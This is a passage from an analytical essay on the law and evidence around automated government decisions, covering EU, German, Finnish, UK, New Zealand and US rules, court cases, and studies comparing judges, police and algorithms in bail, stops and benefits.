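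The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists amendments on research, sensitive data and data breaches, but none to Article 22. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* says talks will begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Article 22 remains unchanged for now, but the Commission's version could still return in the talks.

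### Automation only where no discretion exists

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and officials have no room for judgement. German law distinguishes two kinds of room for judgement, and either one rules out full automation. An official may be free to choose between outcomes, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegal building. She may also have some leeway in deciding whether a legal term applies, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post.

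German law clearly bars full automation of decisions that involve discretion, but this rule doesn't govern the offices that decide most cases and affect the most people. Taxes and social benefits have their own codes, which lack this strict bar and allow full automation unless something in the case gives an official a reason to handle it.

German law also requires an authority that uses automated systems to consider relevant facts that a person has supplied and the system would have missed. This is useful in unusual cases, such as that of the driver who was taking an injured child to hospital, who could insist that the authority consider his reason.

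Finland, which changed its law in 2023, allows an authority to automate a decision if nothing in the case needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the part that does. For example, an official could decide whether a claimant's circumstances are exceptional, and a program could then calculate the payment. The program must follow rules that people wrote in advance on the basis of the law. The person concerned must be able to ask for a free review by a human, unless she got everything she asked for.

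The requirement that people write the rules excludes any model that learns its own rule from past cases. This addresses Ford's complaint that nobody can state such a model's procedure as a rule. An inspector can enforce the requirement by asking to see the rules. But Finland lets a program apply policy to a person without an official, and Ford's broad ban on enforcement by AI seems to forbid that if the program counts as AI. The experiment with 52 speeding programs showed that rules people write can still produce absurd results, so a law like Finland's needs somebody with authority, not only a programmer, to approve the rules.

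### A narrow ban on predicting crime

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. One ban covers software that assesses or predicts a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The Act appeals to the presumption of innocence and states that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, not on things like their nationality, number of children, debts or type of car.

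For example, a police force may not use software that lists likely burglars based on their age, debts and address. But the ban doesn't apply to software that supports a human assessment of whether someone took part in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. Detectives with fingerprints and a list of suspects could use a program to sort their evidence. The ban also generally doesn't cover software that predicts which streets will have burglaries, because it doesn't assess individuals. Ford objected to AI that recommends where police should patrol, so his objection goes well beyond this ban.

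This ban, too, covers only tools based "solely" on profiling, so a supplier can add facts about a known offence to its model, or an official's own assessment, and argue that the ban no longer applies. The tool would then probably count as "high-risk" under the Act, which means it is legal but regulated. The Act also lets each country decide whether regulators can fine public authorities, although the police are the most likely to break this ban.

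Even so, the ban shows that a legislature can exclude machines from a decision if it names the purpose narrowly. An official can more easily tell whether she is using a program to predict crimes by individuals than whether she is using it for "policy". But the ban doesn't cover most of what worries the critics.

### Required oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. High-risk systems include those that assess eligibility for public benefits and many used by police, border authorities and courts. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with enough competence, training and authority.

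Inspectors can check whether a program has an override button and whether staff attended a course, but not easily whether anyone thinks before approving a recommendation. Researchers have to test whether officials catch errors.

Those duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in May the EU institutions agreed to amend the Act, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Benefit and policing systems are in the earlier group. Until then, people in the EU assessed by these systems have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

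In the United States, the White House budget office sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Abiri cites its 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, as an example of officials writing conditions for legitimacy into rules, but the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. The new memorandum applies its safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, train staff, provide human oversight and offer people a human review where appropriate. M-25-21 dropped the 2024 instruction to let people opt out where practicable.

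The memorandum's phrase "a principal basis" resembles the European court's "draws strongly". Under both, a human signature doesn't exempt a system from the rules, because the test is how much the software influences the outcome. But someone harmed by an agency generally can't sue it for breaking a White House memorandum. The memorandum also doesn't bind the states, which run unemployment insurance, so it wouldn't govern Nevada's plan for drafting appeal rulings.

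In *Automation Rights*, the legal scholar Orly Lobel (2024) thinks these laws have their priorities backwards. She observes that lawmakers in Europe and America insist on a human most firmly when the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. If a machine makes fewer errors, adding a human does the most harm where errors are most serious.

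This is a good objection to requiring oversight without checking whether it helps. But her examples from medicine and transport don't carry over well to benefits and bail. Doctors usually find out whether a scan showed a tumour, and car crashes are obvious. An agency that wrongly refuses a claim may never learn of its mistake unless the claimant can reach somebody who will look into it. For such decisions, human reviewers also help discover errors, and without them the agency would have less evidence that its machine was accurate.

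### What courts say the state owes a person

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents complained that officials had cut off their welfare payments without a hearing. The US Supreme Court held that the state must hold the hearing before it stops the payments, because someone who is eligible may otherwise have nothing to live on while she waits. The state must give her notice with reasons, and let her present her case orally and question the witnesses against her. The court thought letters were inadequate because many recipients couldn't write well enough to make their case. The decision-maker must be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and explain the result.

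A program could send the notice and explain its reasons, and a language model could now help a claimant write a better letter. It's harder to see how she could cross-examine a risk score. The judges assumed a human decision-maker, though they had no reason to consider any other kind. The court soon limited the ruling. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which required judges to weigh the burden of extra procedure, it held that disability benefits could stop before a hearing. Even within one country, then, whether a person is owed a hearing before her benefits stop depends on which benefit she receives.

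Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge referred to his high scores on COMPAS and gave him six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret.

The state's supreme court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must give other reasons that would justify the sentence without the score. The report containing the score must also warn them that the method is secret, that the score describes groups of offenders and not the individual, and that some studies have questioned whether it treats minorities fairly. The court thought it was enough that Loomis could check the facts used to produce his scores.

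Checking the facts matters, since one answer can change a COMPAS score a great deal. But a defendant who doesn't know how much each answer counts can't tell which ones are worth disputing. The other safeguards are easy to satisfy on paper. A judge can read the warnings, be influenced by the score anyway, and write down reasons that would have justified the same sentence without the score. Nobody could then show from the ruling that the score had affected the sentence.

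SyRI was a Dutch system that combined records from several agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but the government hadn't disclosed SyRI's risk model or indicators, and nobody had to tell people that they had been flagged. As a result, neither the public nor the court could check whether the system discriminated.

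A SyRI flag led only to a possible investigation, and the judges left open whether the flag was an automated decision under Article 22. They didn't need to answer that because they found that a flag had a significant effect on a person's private life. Courts can therefore stop a system without deciding whether the machine or the official made the decision. The English Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2020 when it ruled against a police force's use of facial recognition, as did a South African court in 2025 in a case about automated checks on applicants for a social grant.

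The facts of *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) resemble those of the earlier speeding case, in which the authority inferred from a register who was driving. A deputy looked up the number plate of a pickup truck and learned that the owner's licence had been revoked. He hadn't seen the driver's face or any traffic offence, but he assumed, correctly, that the owner was driving and stopped the truck. The Supreme Court held eight to one that the assumption gave him enough suspicion for a brief stop. It would not have been enough if he had known something that contradicted it, such as that the owner was in his sixties and the driver looked about twenty. Justice Sotomayor dissented, partly because the state had offered no evidence from the deputy's training or experience to support the assumption.

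The deputy did little more than look up the plate and assume the owner was driving. A plate reader connected to the register could supply the same grounds for suspicion far more often. Suppose that 1% of passing cars belong to someone whose licence has been revoked. A deputy who checks 50 plates a shift would find about one every two shifts. A reader that checks 10,000 cars a day would find about 100, and if somebody else were driving 30 of them, the police would apparently have legal grounds to stop 30 innocent drivers a day. The judges weren't asked about a system on that scale, and they set no minimum for how often the assumption must be right.

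None of these courts decided whether a person has a right to a human judge, but American law sometimes guarantees a human decision-maker indirectly. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Right to a Human Regulator?* compares the debate about machine decisions with *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that people facing civil penalties for securities fraud are entitled to a jury trial. Although the dispute had nothing to do with machines, the ruling keeps them from giving the verdict in such cases because juries consist of people.

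### Britain and New Zealand loosen the rules

Britain kept its own copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it, with effect from February 2026. Under the old rule, organisations needed one of the narrow exceptions to make a significant decision about someone by machine alone. Now they may generally do so if they tell the person about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. In the ICML paper's terms, Britain has moved from exclusion with exceptions towards a right to contest.

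The government argued that the old rule was unclear and put organisations off useful automation. Campaigners such as the Open Rights Group replied that the change leaves people to discover and challenge bad decisions themselves. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records, so the Act makes less difference to a disability claim than to a parking penalty. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and lets a minister make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Such regulations could make the law clearer, but they also let a minister change which decisions it covers without a new Act.

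New Zealand's old welfare law let the Ministry of Social Development automate only certain listed matters. The Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026 lets the ministry approve a system to "make any decision, exercise any power" under its welfare legislation, subject to safeguards. The ministry's disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), defines an automated decision as one made without substantial human involvement.

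The New Zealand government argues for automating welfare decisions largely because there are so many of them. In the government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the minister, Louise Upston, said that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward, and that automation would free case managers to help people find work. The Ministry of Social Development's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* estimates that granting a winter heating payment by hand to more than 900,000 people would take about 600 full-time staff eight weeks. It also mentions young Māori mothers who found face-to-face appointments stressful and stigmatising and might welcome an automatic payment. This supports Huq's point that a human hearing isn't always the more respectful option.

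Critics objected to how broad the power was and how quickly Parliament granted it. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law* criticized the lack of committee hearings and public submissions on the bill. According to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026), a Labour member complained that officials had blacked out the impact statement's description of the problem to be solved. Others recalled Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. The Green Party (2026) argued that a computer can't tell whether the rules fit a person's situation or weigh how a refusal would affect them.

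The ministry says it will automate only simple decisions. In *Modernising our processes* (2026), its benefits service, Work and Income, promises to use clear criteria where no discretion is needed, not to use generative AI, to tell people when a system made a decision, and to have a person carry out every review. This is close to the German rule, but Germany's limit is in a statute, while New Zealand's Parliament authorised automating "any decision" and left the ministry to set the limit. The impact statement acknowledges that the ministry was already automating some processes that contain discretionary decisions, although it had clear legal authority only for some child-support payments.

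The Act requires the ministry to have a standard that covers accuracy, bias, transparency and human oversight, among other things. The ministry must consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission about the standard, but has the power to approve it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner (2025) had asked for a review of the existing standard before an earlier expansion. According to the disclosure statement, the office supported the stronger safeguards in the 2026 bill but remained concerned about the general power.

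The Ministry of Social Development's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) shows that a simple rule can have severe effects. Since 1 July 2026 the ministry has used an automated system in its reviews of benefits for people who care for orphans and other children whose parents can't support them. The system continues the benefit if the carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends it if she doesn't reply by the deadline. Neither decision requires judgement, but a carer whose letter went to an old address will lose money she is entitled to.

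The American judges in *Goldberg* required a hearing before payments stop, whereas New Zealand relies on advance notice and a human review for anyone who asks. An American recipient who ignores the notice can also lose her benefit without a hearing, so the two systems differ less than they seem to. But the hearing before the cut is a constitutional right in the United States, while New Zealand's Parliament could extend automatic suspension to more benefits in a day. Both arrangements are lawful where they apply, but that doesn't settle which is fairer. Parliament's vote doesn't resolve Ford's objection that a legislature shouldn't hand such decisions to a machine. It does give the system some of the democratic authority that Schmitz and Bryson ask for, if ministers and officials really answer for the results.

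Within months, a problem came to light under a related law, which since 2025 had required some New Zealand beneficiaries to confirm their circumstances at least once a year. Otago Daily Times' *People missed out on benefit payments after second MSD error* reported that the ministry had suspended payments to some people who had sent in what it asked for, because it hadn't finished processing their replies by the deadline. The ministry apologised and paid the missing money, but couldn't say how many people it had affected. The Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), a union statement, blamed staff cuts and predicted bigger mistakes as automation grows.

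The ministry blamed a backlog, so the episode doesn't show that software misapplied a rule. But a program that stops payments at a deadline relies on someone recording the replies by then. The people who lost their payments would also have had to complain to the same overstretched staff.

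## Past decisions compared with predictions

Legislators who require a human reviewer assume that the reviewer will decide better than the software, at least in some cases. Researchers can test this assumption on officials' past decisions. They build a model from the facts those officials had and estimate what would have happened if the model had decided. They test the model on cases that weren't used to build it, because a model can fit the quirks of familiar cases and still do badly on new ones.

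A study that compares past decisions with predictions needs a recorded outcome, such as whether a defendant came back to court. It also needs a way to estimate what would have happened if the official had decided differently, which is usually harder.

### Formulas and experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions, such as which prisoners would violate parole, with those of simple formulas. The experts weighed the facts in their heads, while the formulas combined them the same way every time. By the 1990s there were 136 such comparisons from a wide range of fields. Grove and Meehl concluded in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula was "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the expert.

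*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas had a modest advantage over human judgement, with about 10% greater accuracy on average. Formulas did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. An agency might still choose a formula because it is cheaper and treats identical files identically.

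These reviews are more than twenty-five years old, and many of the experts in them were clinicians, so they are only indirect evidence about judges or benefits officers. They also compare ways of combining facts, which somebody has to collect first. For example, a nurse has to notice that a patient seems confused before a formula can use that observation.

### Asylum judges who disagree

A simpler check is whether officials agree with each other. TRAC, a nonprofit project that compiles American government records, publishes how often each immigration judge grants asylum. In its November 2025 figures, which cover about six years, grant rates among the judges of the San Francisco court ranged from 4.8% to 97.1%. In 2007, TRAC had already found one judge in New York who denied 91.6% of applicants and others who denied only 9.5%.

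Some of this variation is unrelated to the judges' views. One judge may hear more cases of people who are detained, lack lawyers, or come from countries where persecution is rarer. Such differences seem unlikely to explain a gap as wide as San Francisco's, but the raw rates don't show how much of it they explain.

According to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026. The Trump administration had fired many judges and appointed others, but of the 130 who decided cases throughout the fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and their denial rates rose by 33 percentage points on average. Immigration judges work for the Justice Department, so they are more exposed to political pressure than ordinary judges.

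If nearly every asylum judge denies nearly everyone, the judges will agree more, but that doesn't make their decisions more accurate. A model trained to imitate the rulings of 2021 would treat many applicants differently from one trained on those of 2026. Researchers can use asylum records to measure disagreement, but not to tell which judge or model is right, because the court's files don't record what happened to people after their return.

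### Who gets released before trial

Bail is easier to study because courts record who fails to appear. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, explain that the city's judges decide whether to release a defendant by predicting whether he will return to court. They call this prediction intrinsically hard even for experienced judges, because people generally reason badly about probabilities.

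The best-known comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). They used records of several hundred thousand people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a machine-learning model to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court. The model used the current charge, criminal record and age, but not race.

In one simulation, the model released as many people as the judges had, and crime fell by up to 24.7%. In another, it jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The main New York simulation counted missed court dates as "crime", but when the researchers looked at other outcomes, they found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime.

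The gains are possible because the judges jailed some people with a low predicted risk and released others with a high one. But a judge may have predicted the risk correctly and had other goals. She might release a risky defendant because he looks after a small child, or care more about violence or racial inequality than about missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of these possibilities and found that the model could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities. They couldn't check goals that the data didn't record, such as concern for the child.

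The simulations also assume that the court would do what the model recommends, and real judges might not.

### The defendants whose outcomes nobody saw

A judge may know things that aren't in the file, and this can make a model look better than it is. Suppose that 100 young defendants look identical on paper, but 50 of them have relatives in the courtroom. The judge releases those 50, and 5 of them miss a court date. She jails the other 50, of whom 20 would have missed one. A model trained only on the people she released will predict a 10% risk for all 100, when the true figure is 25%. It will recommend releasing people she had good reason to jail, and the error won't show up in the records because those people had no chance to miss a court date.

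Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using the large differences in leniency between judges. The courts assigned cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

For example, suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. Researchers know how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release. They treat the 10 that the model rates as riskiest as if they had been jailed, which leaves 80 released, the same number as the strict judge. If 8 of those 80 missed a court date and 12 of the strict judge's 80 did, the model's selection was better. The researchers didn't have to guess what any jailed person would have done.

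This method only tests whom to jail in addition to those the lenient judge jailed. It can't show what would happen if a court released people whom even the most lenient judges kept in jail. Simulating their release requires assumptions about their behavior, so the estimates of 24.7% and 41.9% are less certain than the finding that a model can choose better than strict judges do. A current language model might use information about the relatives from the court transcript, but it still couldn't determine what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

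A later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan suggests that the errors may be concentrated among some judges. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges in New York City made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, Courthouse News reported in 2024. Because that figure is a minimum, other judges may have made such mistakes too. Still, if a court could identify the judges who predict worst, it might retrain them before replacing any judges with software.

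### Stops that rarely found a weapon

New York's police stopped and questioned people on the street millions of times between 2008 and 2012. For each stop, officers had to record on a form what they suspected and why. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, used these forms to estimate how likely officers were to find a weapon in each stop.

They studied the roughly 760,000 stops in which officers suspected illegal possession of a weapon. They trained a model on the stops from 2009 and 2010, then tested it on about 288,000 from 2011 and 2012. The model used only what an officer could have known before the stop, such as the time and place, the person's sex, race, age and build, and the reasons the officer gave. Kleinberg's model did not include race.

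Police found a weapon in only 3% of the tested stops, and it was usually a knife. In 43% of the stops, the predicted chance of finding one was below 1%. American police need "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone, but the courts haven't defined that as a percentage. In a 2013 lawsuit over the practice, an analysis that sorted officers' written reasons by hand classified only 5% of all stops as unjustified, though the judge thought the true share was considerably higher. The model gives a more direct answer because it is based on how often officers found weapons when they gave those reasons.

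The chance of finding a weapon was below 1% in 49% of the stops of Black people and 19% of the stops of white people. Much of the gap came from where the police worked, since they stopped people on weaker evidence in areas with more crime, especially in public housing. But location didn't explain all of it. Officers found weapons on 2.5% of the Black people they stopped, and the researchers estimated that they would have found weapons on 3.8% of white people stopped in similar circumstances. This suggests that officers required less evidence to stop a Black person.

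### A rule with three items

Officers could have found half of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops that the full model rated most likely to find one. But the model had 7,705 variables, including combinations, and Goel and colleagues doubted that a police department would adopt such an opaque model. They reduced it to a rule that an officer could apply in her head. She adds 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sights and sounds of criminal activity and 1 for a suspicious bulge, and makes the stop only if the total reaches a threshold set for the area.

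This rule would have found half of the weapons with 8% of the stops, so simplifying it reduced performance very little. It leaves out "furtive movements", a reason on the police form that had no weight in the simpler model behind the rule. A version that used one threshold for the whole city did much worse.

In the two test years, the police would have made about 265,000 fewer stops and missed about 4,300 weapons, or roughly one weapon for every 60 stops avoided. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the weapons were and how much harm a stop does, and the model doesn't measure either.

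The police may also have had goals other than finding weapons, such as deterring people from carrying them. However, Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues used a cost-benefit analysis in *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing* to argue that stops in Nashville and New York didn't achieve their stated public-safety goals. If they are right, making far fewer stops matters more than choosing them more carefully.

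Unseen outcomes are a problem here too. Nobody searched the people whom officers ignored, so an officer can use the rule only to decide which of her intended stops to drop, not whom else to stop. Officers also fill in the form after the stop, and there is evidence that they follow standard scripts when justifying stops. If a suspicious object became the way to reach the threshold, officers might start to report more suspicious objects. Goel and colleagues expected the rule to need regular updates as officers' behaviour changed.

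People's decisions can also improve without a formula. After several court rulings and the election of a mayor who opposed the tactic, weapon stops fell by 88% between the last four months of 2012 and the same months of 2013, and the share that found a weapon rose from 3% to 11%. If the model had chosen the same number of stops, about 17% would have found one, so political and legal pressure produced more than half of the improvement possible with the model.

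### Is this the AI that Ford objects to?

The decision to stop a pedestrian and look for a weapon is almost the same as the highway patrol's decision to stop a driver, which Ford reserves for humans. In *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, Ford says policy needs "clear and understandable reasons" why some behaviour is grounds for suspicion. The rule with three items provides such reasons. A city could print the rule on a card, residents could dispute it, and a judge could ask the officer what object she had seen.

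However, a computer chose the items and their weights by fitting a formula to past stops, and Ford expects even a readable rule book made this way to preserve past mistakes. That happened only partly in New York, because the researchers trained the model on whether officers found a weapon, not on whom they chose to stop. A reason that officers often gave but that rarely led to a weapon therefore received no weight in the model. Black people made up 61% of those police stopped for suspected weapons, but 49% of those in the tenth of stops that the rule scored highest.

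Officers' habits still affect the rule. An object counts as suspicious if an officer thought so, and officers may be quicker to think so when a Black person is carrying it. The area thresholds also come from past policing. They are high in many places where officers made a lot of fruitless stops, and zero in parts of lower Manhattan, so the rule wouldn't prevent any stop there.

Ford's main objection would therefore apply to the full model if officers carried it on a handheld computer and stopped whomever it selected, but not to a short published rule, which some people wouldn't call AI at all. Ford's ban on any AI influence over policy seems to cover the short rule too. But the ban is hard to defend once elected people have debated and adopted the rule, as it is for other readable rule books.

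### How well can anyone predict?

An algorithm can predict better than judges or police officers and still predict badly. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed people recruited online short descriptions of defendants in Florida and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants, who had no training, did about as well as COMPAS, the commercial risk score from the *Loomis* case, with both right about two-thirds of the time. Fewer than half of the defendants were rearrested, so answering "no" every time would also have been right more than half the time.

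*Psychological AI*, a psychology article, uses this result to question why courts need a secret formula with more than 130 variables. It recommends choosing a few facts and rounding their weights, much as Goel and colleagues did. Dressel and Farid's results support this, because a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions roughly matched COMPAS.

Their finding about untrained people holds up less well. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but found that algorithms outperformed people on all three other datasets they tried. The gap was especially large when participants weren't told after each answer whether they were right. Algorithms also outperformed people when both had more information about each defendant.

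These conditions are closer to those in a courtroom, where a judge rarely learns promptly how her predictions turned out and never learns it for the people she jails. But Lin's participants weren't judges, so their mistakes are weak evidence of how a particular court would perform.

Better methods may not make some outcomes much easier to predict. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of a competition in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes in the lives of children and their families, such as school grades and eviction. The teams had years of detailed survey data and could use any method. The best predictions weren't very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple model with a few variables.

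Today's more powerful models still can't recover information that the data don't contain. A teenager's grades may depend on an illness or a new teacher that no earlier survey could have recorded. The competition provides little evidence about whether officials would do better, because none took part. Its results are mainly a reason not to assume that a large amount of data about someone is enough to predict her future.

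This matters most when the decision is severe. Suppose a court's model correctly estimates that each of 100 defendants has a 40% chance of missing a court date. Jailing them all would prevent 40 missed dates but lock up 60 people who would have come. Sending all 100 a reminder would do those 60 no harm.

### What an arrest measures

Studies of reoffending often count arrests, because nobody has a record of all crimes. An arrest depends on what a person did, but also on whether the police were there and chose to act.

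Two neighbourhoods might each have 1,000 residents, 200 of whom use illegal drugs. If police arrest half of the users in the first and a quarter in the second, the records will contain 100 arrests from the first and 50 from the second. A model trained on these records will rate residents of the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. If police patrol the same way next year, the prediction will look accurate, because researchers will test it against new arrests. Comparing the model with a judge doesn't solve this, because researchers would test her predictions against the same faulty records.

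This problem affects Kleinberg's and Goel's main results less. A court notices any defendant who fails to appear, and an officer who searches someone usually discovers whether he has a weapon. Neither measure is perfect. For example, a defendant may miss a hearing because he was in hospital or couldn't get time off work, and the record may not distinguish him from one who fled. But these studies are better evidence about prediction than studies that treat an arrest as proof of a crime.

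### Should predictions decide?

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan criticize the whole practice of using machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. They identify seven flaws that recur in such systems and argue that these flaws undermine the claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency that make the systems attractive.

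A good prediction may not lead to a good decision, since the decision itself can change what happens. A defendant who spends a month in jail may lose her job and become more likely to steal. A model that predicts only what she would do if released does not account for this effect. Wang and colleagues also point out that the recorded outcome often differs from what the agency cares about, that a model may be used on a different population from the one it was trained on, and that the people affected have little chance to contest the result.

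These are good reasons to demand evidence before a court or agency adopts such a system, but they give weaker support for returning the decision to an official. A judge who jails someone because she fears he will flee is also making a prediction. Her prediction may be less accurate than the model's, and she too has limited knowledge of how jail will affect him. The critique is strongest where the state could stop relying on predictions altogether.

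In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether COMPAS would be just if it had no racial disparities. Jailing people for what they might do arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents, and this objection would remain even if the predictions improved. He says people ought to debate this, but doesn't settle it himself. He also mentions the worry that better risk scores could delay deeper reforms, but concedes that this is hard to test.

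New York tried such a reform in January 2020, when a new law let many people arrested for nonviolent crimes go free without bail, whatever their perceived risk. According to Yale Scientific, one report projected that the law could reduce the number of people in jail before trial by 43%. Dressel welcomed it because she thinks nobody should lose their liberty before a fair trial on the basis of risk. The projected reduction is about as large as the one in Kleinberg's simulation, but the simulation held missed court dates constant, while under the law they might rise. The state later gave judges back some of their power to set bail.

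## What officials do with an algorithm's advice

A court that wants better predictions can show the judge a risk score and still leave the ruling to her. Many governments have adopted some version of this compromise. It is meant to combine the consistency of software with an official's ability to notice mistakes and make exceptions, but it works only if the official can tell when to follow the advice.

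### Two objections to the human in the loop

Ford rejects the compromise because he expects officials to accept recommendations out of laziness and blame the machine for any mistakes. In *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, he says this reduces the official to "a cog in the machine".

For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that they all rely on people being able to oversee algorithms, which most research suggests they can't do. People follow bad advice, reject good advice, and can't judge how accurate the advice is. For example, police in London who checked matches from live facial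 recognition thought the computer was right three times as often as it was.

Green also thinks the job itself makes little sense. An agency buys software because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. He finds a similar contradiction in the *Loomis* ruling, which let judges see COMPAS scores but upheld the sentence because it would have been the same without them. If a score changes nothing, there is no reason to use it, and if it is supposed to improve sentences, it has to change some of them. (The court did leave other uses for the score, such as setting the conditions of probation, so the contradiction isn't complete.)

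Green worries most that a promise of human review makes faulty tools look legitimate. Austria's employment service praised the precision of an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but called it only a "second opinion" when people criticised it. The promise also shifts blame to frontline staff. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

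Ford expects officials to agree with the algorithm too often, while Green expects them to agree and disagree in the wrong cases. Frequent overrides would be evidence against Ford's prediction but not against Green's. To test both, researchers need to know how often officials override the advice and whether doing so improves their decisions.

### Automation bias in experiments

Much of the early research on automation bias studied people, such as pilots, who monitored automatic equipment. Some missed a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and others followed a wrong instruction even though their other instruments contradicted it. Green cites research showing that experts make these errors too, and that training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

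It is less clear that officials trust a computer more than they would trust a person. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that conflicted with it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, which had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants.

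The second experiment found a different problem, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from a person or a machine. The third experiment, which used civil servants, didn't find this, but it took place shortly after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful. If selective adherence is common in ordinary times, officials will be least likely to catch an algorithm's mistakes about the people they are already prejudiced against.

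In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked people online to predict how defendants would behave and showed some of them a risk score. Those who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the score alone. The score also raised participants' risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

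In a 2021 experiment with 2,140 people, Green and Chen studied participants' predictions separately from their decisions. Participants who saw a risk score made better predictions, but they also gave risk more weight when deciding whom to detain, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In a similar task about government loans, the score made people more cautious and reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. Nobody had told them to care more about risk. These results support Ford's position independently of his argument about laziness, because the score influenced policy even though people thought about their decisions and made them themselves.

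Those participants were members of the public. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Those given a discriminatory system were as likely to follow its recommendations as those given one designed to be fair. In later discussions, participants said they often put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to override the system.

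An overseer who sees one file at a time can't easily notice discrimination. Suppose a system rejects 30% of qualified women and 20% of equally qualified men. Each rejection may look reasonable, since some qualified men were rejected too, and the difference appears only when somebody counts hundreds of cases. An agency therefore can't rely on even conscientious caseworkers to find this kind of bias, and needs someone to analyse the results as a whole.

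### Judges who see a risk score

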